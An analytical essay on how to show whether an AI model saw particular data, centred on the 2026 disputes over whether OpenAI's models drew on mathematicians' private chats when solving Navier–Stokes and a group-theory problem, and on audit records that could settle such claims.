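The strongest evidence that a model hasn't seen later text is a public copy of everything it trained on, along with the code. Anyone can then search the collection for "Roosevelt" or "Czecho-Slovakia". Luo and colleagues could trace two leaks to particular volumes only because they had the whole collection, and they have released the data and code. Critics can also remove suspicious documents, retrain the model and see whether an impressive ability disappears. For a model of TypewriterLM's size, that might cost around $10,000 in rented chips, by a rough calculation from its 7.24 billion weights and 140 billion training tokens. Retraining also helps confirm that the published data could have produced the published model, though it wouldn't expose a few hidden documents.

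Few of the larger projects offered this at first. When talkie came out, Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing talkie* that its weights were free to use and that he hoped the team would release the training data later. The Zurich team promised to publish its data, code and intermediate versions, but an undated copy of its model page (history-llms) lists no public collections.

Even when the training data is open, a non-exposure claim is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. Searching for famous names catches obvious dating mistakes, but it would miss a 1920 revised edition of a physics textbook that was catalogued under 1905 if the text mentions no event after 1905. Retraining on the same files would reproduce the error.

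For recent periods, timestamps could prove that documents existed before a cutoff date. If a developer trained a model only on files covered by Todd's 2017 timestamp of the Internet Archive, an inclusion proof for each file would mean nobody had to trust a catalogue's dates. The developer would still have to prove that training used nothing else. No such timestamps exist from 1913. A hash of a scan made a century later can't date the printed page, so someone has to examine the book.

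## The 2026 disputes over mathematicians' unpublished work

Dates are least useful when the disputed material is older than the model but was never public. Two disputes of this kind arose between mathematicians and OpenAI in August and September 2026. In both, the mathematicians had used OpenAI's products in their unpublished research, and then one of the company's models solved the same problem or a closely related one. The mathematicians wanted to know whether their conversations with those products had helped the model.

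### A year of drafts and 88 hours of agents

The better-known dispute is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, under these equations, a smoothly moving fluid could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The official version of the question is a Millennium Prize Problem, which can be solved either by proving that blowup never happens (versions A and B) or by giving an example of it, in which a smooth outside force may push the fluid (versions C and D).

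Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on this and related problems as a private project. They built on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowup with rough forces. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Buckmaster writes that they put all their drafts into Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. They checked the proof in Lean on 22 August.

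OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's timeline for its proof. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents got different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, while others got easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof of versions C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check it in Lean.

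The two sides spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results the next day, in a rougher state than they wanted, and OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September. The two sides also argued about authorship. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but without Alpöge, because he worked for a competitor.

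During the calls, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He writes that OpenAI's staff told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as writing "I do not know whether our data was used" and "I am not accusing anyone of anything".

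### How similar the proofs are

Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force. He knew of almost nobody else using that approach, and he doubted that a model would choose it within days from the problem statement alone. But the official statement includes versions C and D, which allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to them. If so, some agents would have tried a force whether or not the model had learned anything from the drafts.

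OpenAI argues that the proofs "differ significantly", and that even the Euler results differ because its agents used no force. The absence of a force is reasonable evidence that the agents weren't following the drafts when they solved Euler, since a copied argument would more likely have kept it. The Next Web reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers involved, also said the model solved Euler by entirely different means. Neither point is much evidence that the agents worked independently of the drafts on the Navier–Stokes proof, which uses a smooth force, as the pair's work did.

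A similar approach could also have arisen without a leak. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the idea of using a smooth force. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so they could have found that earlier work without his drafts.

### Two statements in two days

On 8 September OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for this purpose, according to The Next Web.

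These denials are mostly about looking something up. A model can also learn from a draft during training, without anyone opening it later. OpenAI was less certain about this possibility, which it considered unlikely, and wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had improved its models.

The next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI was firmer, telling *The New York Times* it could say "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system, including through training. The new statement covers much less than the first, though most readers would take it as a stronger version.

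| | 8 September | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| Which products | any of OpenAI's | Codex |
| Which period | no limit | about 9 July to 9 September |
| OpenAI's position | influence unlikely, but possible | influence impossible |

The two months include the Euler breakthrough of 15 August and the Lean check a week later, but leave out most of the project, including the months in which the pair worked through the literature and improved earlier results. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noticed this when the Australian broadcaster ABC printed the same wording on 11 September, and asked about "all the other previous work" and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it had not been able to rule out before.

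The two statements are compatible. OpenAI may have known that no chats from after early July had entered the new model's training data. It could have ruled out everything Buckmaster typed in those months without finding any of his chats, while remaining unsure about earlier ones. A training setting on his account could have had the same effect. Both explanations are guesses, because the quoted statement gives no reason. If the first is right, chats take longer to reach training than some other data, since OpenAI's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, mentions data from as late as 6 August.

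If the second statement is right, the model did not learn the Euler proof itself from Buckmaster's Codex sessions, which was the most serious possibility. The earlier drafts contained weaker results and relied on published work, but a model might still have learned from them which approach two specialists thought worth a year of effort.

### Andreas Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had asked OpenAI a similar question a month earlier. On 1 August the company announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first known non-sofic group. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if any finite part of its multiplication table can be approximated as closely as desired by rearrangements of a finite set of objects.

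InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged relying heavily on published work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom was worried about unpublished extensions of that work, which he and a colleague had spent months discussing with ChatGPT. He emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process".

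Answering that question requires one record of what went into the model before it began work and another of what it could read while it worked. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's whole reply on the matter: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

In its Navier–Stokes statement, OpenAI drew the distinction that Sellke had ignored in his reply. When Thom read the statement in September, he concluded that Sellke could only have been answering the half of the question about direct access, and called the reply "plainly dishonest". But Sellke may have checked both halves and reported the result briefly, or may have believed that chats like Thom's never reached the training data. In any case, he gave no evidence for his claim, which was broader than the one OpenAI later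 made about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Thom had turned off training on his chats on 29 June, about five weeks before the announcement. That doesn't rule out training on his earlier chats, because he had been using ChatGPT for months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) notes that opting out does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible. Thom adds that even for later chats, users can't check whether the company respects the setting.

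Thom also argues that most specialists expected a different approach, based on quantum games, to succeed first, so he was surprised that Astra took his route and showed such detailed knowledge of its techniques. This is weak evidence of a leak, because Astra could have learned the techniques from the published papers, and a machine that can try many routes is less likely to avoid an unpopular one. The evidence would be much stronger if the proof contained an idea that appears in Thom's chats and nowhere in print. Thom does not point to such an idea in the posts that The CyberSec Guru quotes. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he does not claim to have proof and wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. As of 10 September, OpenAI had not publicly responded.

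### What "de-identified data" might mean

A company de-identifies data by removing names and other details that point to a person. This protects privacy, but in Thom's words it "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea", so it does little for someone who wants credit for the idea.

The following week, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of the report, *Project Lily*, OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors, who rate and criticise the model's answers and sometimes read whole conversations. They don't see user names, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, though it admits that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Nothing in these accounts connects the programme to Thom, Buckmaster or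 Alpöge.

The programme suggests how a chat could influence a model without its text entering the training data. Suppose a user shares a draft and asks for help with an equation, and the model offers two approaches. A reviewer reads the conversation, sees that the second approach worked, and rates it higher. The developer then trains the next model to prefer answers like the second. That model becomes slightly more likely to try the approach on similar equations, even though a search of its training text would not find the user's draft.

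De-identification can also make it harder for the company to answer questions. If OpenAI removes account names from a million chats and deletes the list linking the chats to accounts, it can't look up which ones came from Buckmaster. "Cannot rule out" may then accurately describe what it knows. Buckmaster could still supply the drafts, and OpenAI or an auditor could search for matching passages, because a formula from an unpublished draft is about as distinctive as a name. That search would find copied text but not the influence of a rating.

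Willison had a more basic complaint, that AI companies don't explain what they mean when they say they use people's data to improve a model's performance. The phrase could cover anything from counting how often users press a button to training on every word they type.

### Applying the three claims

A timestamp could settle claim 1, that each proof existed by a certain date. A hash of the pair's Lean file, timestamped on 22 August, would prove that they had the Euler result ten days before OpenAI launched its agents. OpenAI doesn't dispute this, and recognises their priority for the forced Euler equations.

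A hash of OpenAI's Lean file from 6 September would prove that OpenAI finished its proof before the pair's papers came out the next day. The other side has already provided fairly good evidence of this, since Buckmaster writes that OpenAI told him on 6 September about a proof of roughly 100 pages. The published papers therefore almost certainly didn't influence OpenAI's proof, but the drafts and rumours could have.

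Claim 2 is awkward to apply here because a year of research doesn't come into existence on a single day. To show from dates alone that the Euler proof of 15 August had no influence, OpenAI would need a model whose weights were final before that date. To rule out influence from any part of the project, it would need a model finalized before the first draft, most of a year earlier.

The model that solved Navier–Stokes doesn't meet either condition. OpenAI started training it on 28 August, switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort, and was still training it when the company announced the result. The model beat its predecessors within four days of 28 August, so it had probably started from existing weights, in which case the data used to train those weights matters too.

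This means that OpenAI can't clear the model with dates alone and has to show what the training used (claim 3), though none of this suggests that the drafts were in the data. Dates don't clear the model in Thom's case either, because his conversations from before 29 June are older than the 1 August announcement and there is no public hash of the weights that found the proof.

### Records that could settle the question

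In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe how they got a result, as experimental scientists describe their equipment. He wants OpenAI to document the agents, the training data, the prompts and the dates. One commenter objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to account for their inspiration, and that a proof checked by computer is already easier to verify than most. This is a good reply about whether the proof is correct, but it doesn't help decide who deserves credit for it.

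The prompts would be the easiest to release, and OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them. They could show whether an employee steered the agents towards a particular method, but a single prompt is not enough to establish this. Buckmaster writes that OpenAI's staff showed him one as evidence that they had simply given the model the problem. During the call he learned that Codex had helped to write it, that a whole team was involved, and that the agents had started on other problems. OpenAI confirms in its account that staff used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups.

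The agents also sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. An auditor could use these messages, their timestamps and a record of the web pages the agents opened to find out when the decisive idea first appeared and whether an agent had just read something relevant. To find out where the model got an idea that it produced unprompted, the auditor would need a training transcript covering the new model, any model it started from and any model whose output it learned from.

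Account records might be quicker to check. For Thom, Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI could disclose each account's training setting on each date, whether it had selected any of their conversations for training or review, and which datasets those conversations entered. Thom has asked for much of this. If OpenAI never selected any of their conversations, saying so would be a much better answer than a general denial, although outsiders would need an auditor to confirm it. If OpenAI can no longer link accounts to selected conversations, it could say so.

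Without OpenAI's help, mathematicians can compare its published proofs with their own drafts and look for shared features that the mathematics doesn't require, such as an odd choice of notation, an unnecessary step or the same small mistake. ProofCouncil's reuse of the labels in a published proof about Möbius bands was evidence of this kind. Several such features from an unpublished draft would be strong evidence that the model had been exposed to it, but finding none would be weak evidence against exposure, since a model can easily restate an argument in its own notation.

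A repeated run would test a slightly different question, whether the new model needed the pair's Euler proof. OpenAI could give the same prompts to a model whose weights were final before 15 August. If that model found the Navier–Stokes proof, the new model could have done without the Euler proof. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the older model may just be weaker. Retraining the new model without the disputed chats would be a fairer comparison, but very expensive. The agents alone cost "millions of dollars", according to executives quoted by Mills, and Willison calculates that their output would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Since the agents' search depends partly on luck, one run of each model might not be enough.

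Outsiders can't do these experiments or look for a canary string in the model, because OpenAI has not released it. A group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on such announcements later called on companies to release details of how they get their results. According to Woit, it also asked them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers can't use.

### Influence through rumour

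OpenAI has acknowledged that it began the effort because of rumours that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Their work therefore influenced OpenAI's proof in the broadest sense, even if no model trained on it, and training records would not show that influence.

Knowing that a solution exists can justify an expensive search for it. Suppose a company values a proof at $100 million and the search costs $10 million. If the company thinks the search has a 2% chance of success, the expected return is $2 million and the search isn't worth paying for. If a rumour that a proof exists raises that estimate to 30%, the expected return is $30 million, and the company has a good reason to start 10,000 agents even though it has learned no mathematics. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for somebody to set agents to find it.

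OpenAI says it started on 1 September because of the rumours and the sudden improvement in its new model. Even without the rumours, it might have tried the Millennium problems within weeks. The rumours probably affected when it started, and perhaps how much it was willing to spend.

A rumour can also include a hint about the method. Woit heard that Alpöge told people at Anthropic the pair had nearly solved the problem, and that the news then reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about their approach. This is hearsay, and OpenAI denies seeing any of the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumours were on the internet, but the earliest online version Woit found was from 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it heard them. Woit may have missed an earlier post, or the first rumours may have spread privately.

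The difference matters because a very short hint could save a lot of work. The five words "They used a smooth force" would direct attention to two of the four versions of the problem. On OpenAI's account, its agents didn't need the hint because it gave them all four versions. If the early prompts show that the agents were divided fairly evenly between the versions, that would support OpenAI. If they show that most agents were working with a force before any result justified it, somebody may have passed on a tip.

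The tip would be in an email, a staff chat or somebody's memory of a conversation, so even a complete list of training documents would not contain it. Mathematicians had this problem long before AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. Soon afterwards, that researcher posted a similar result, and nobody could do much to correct the record.
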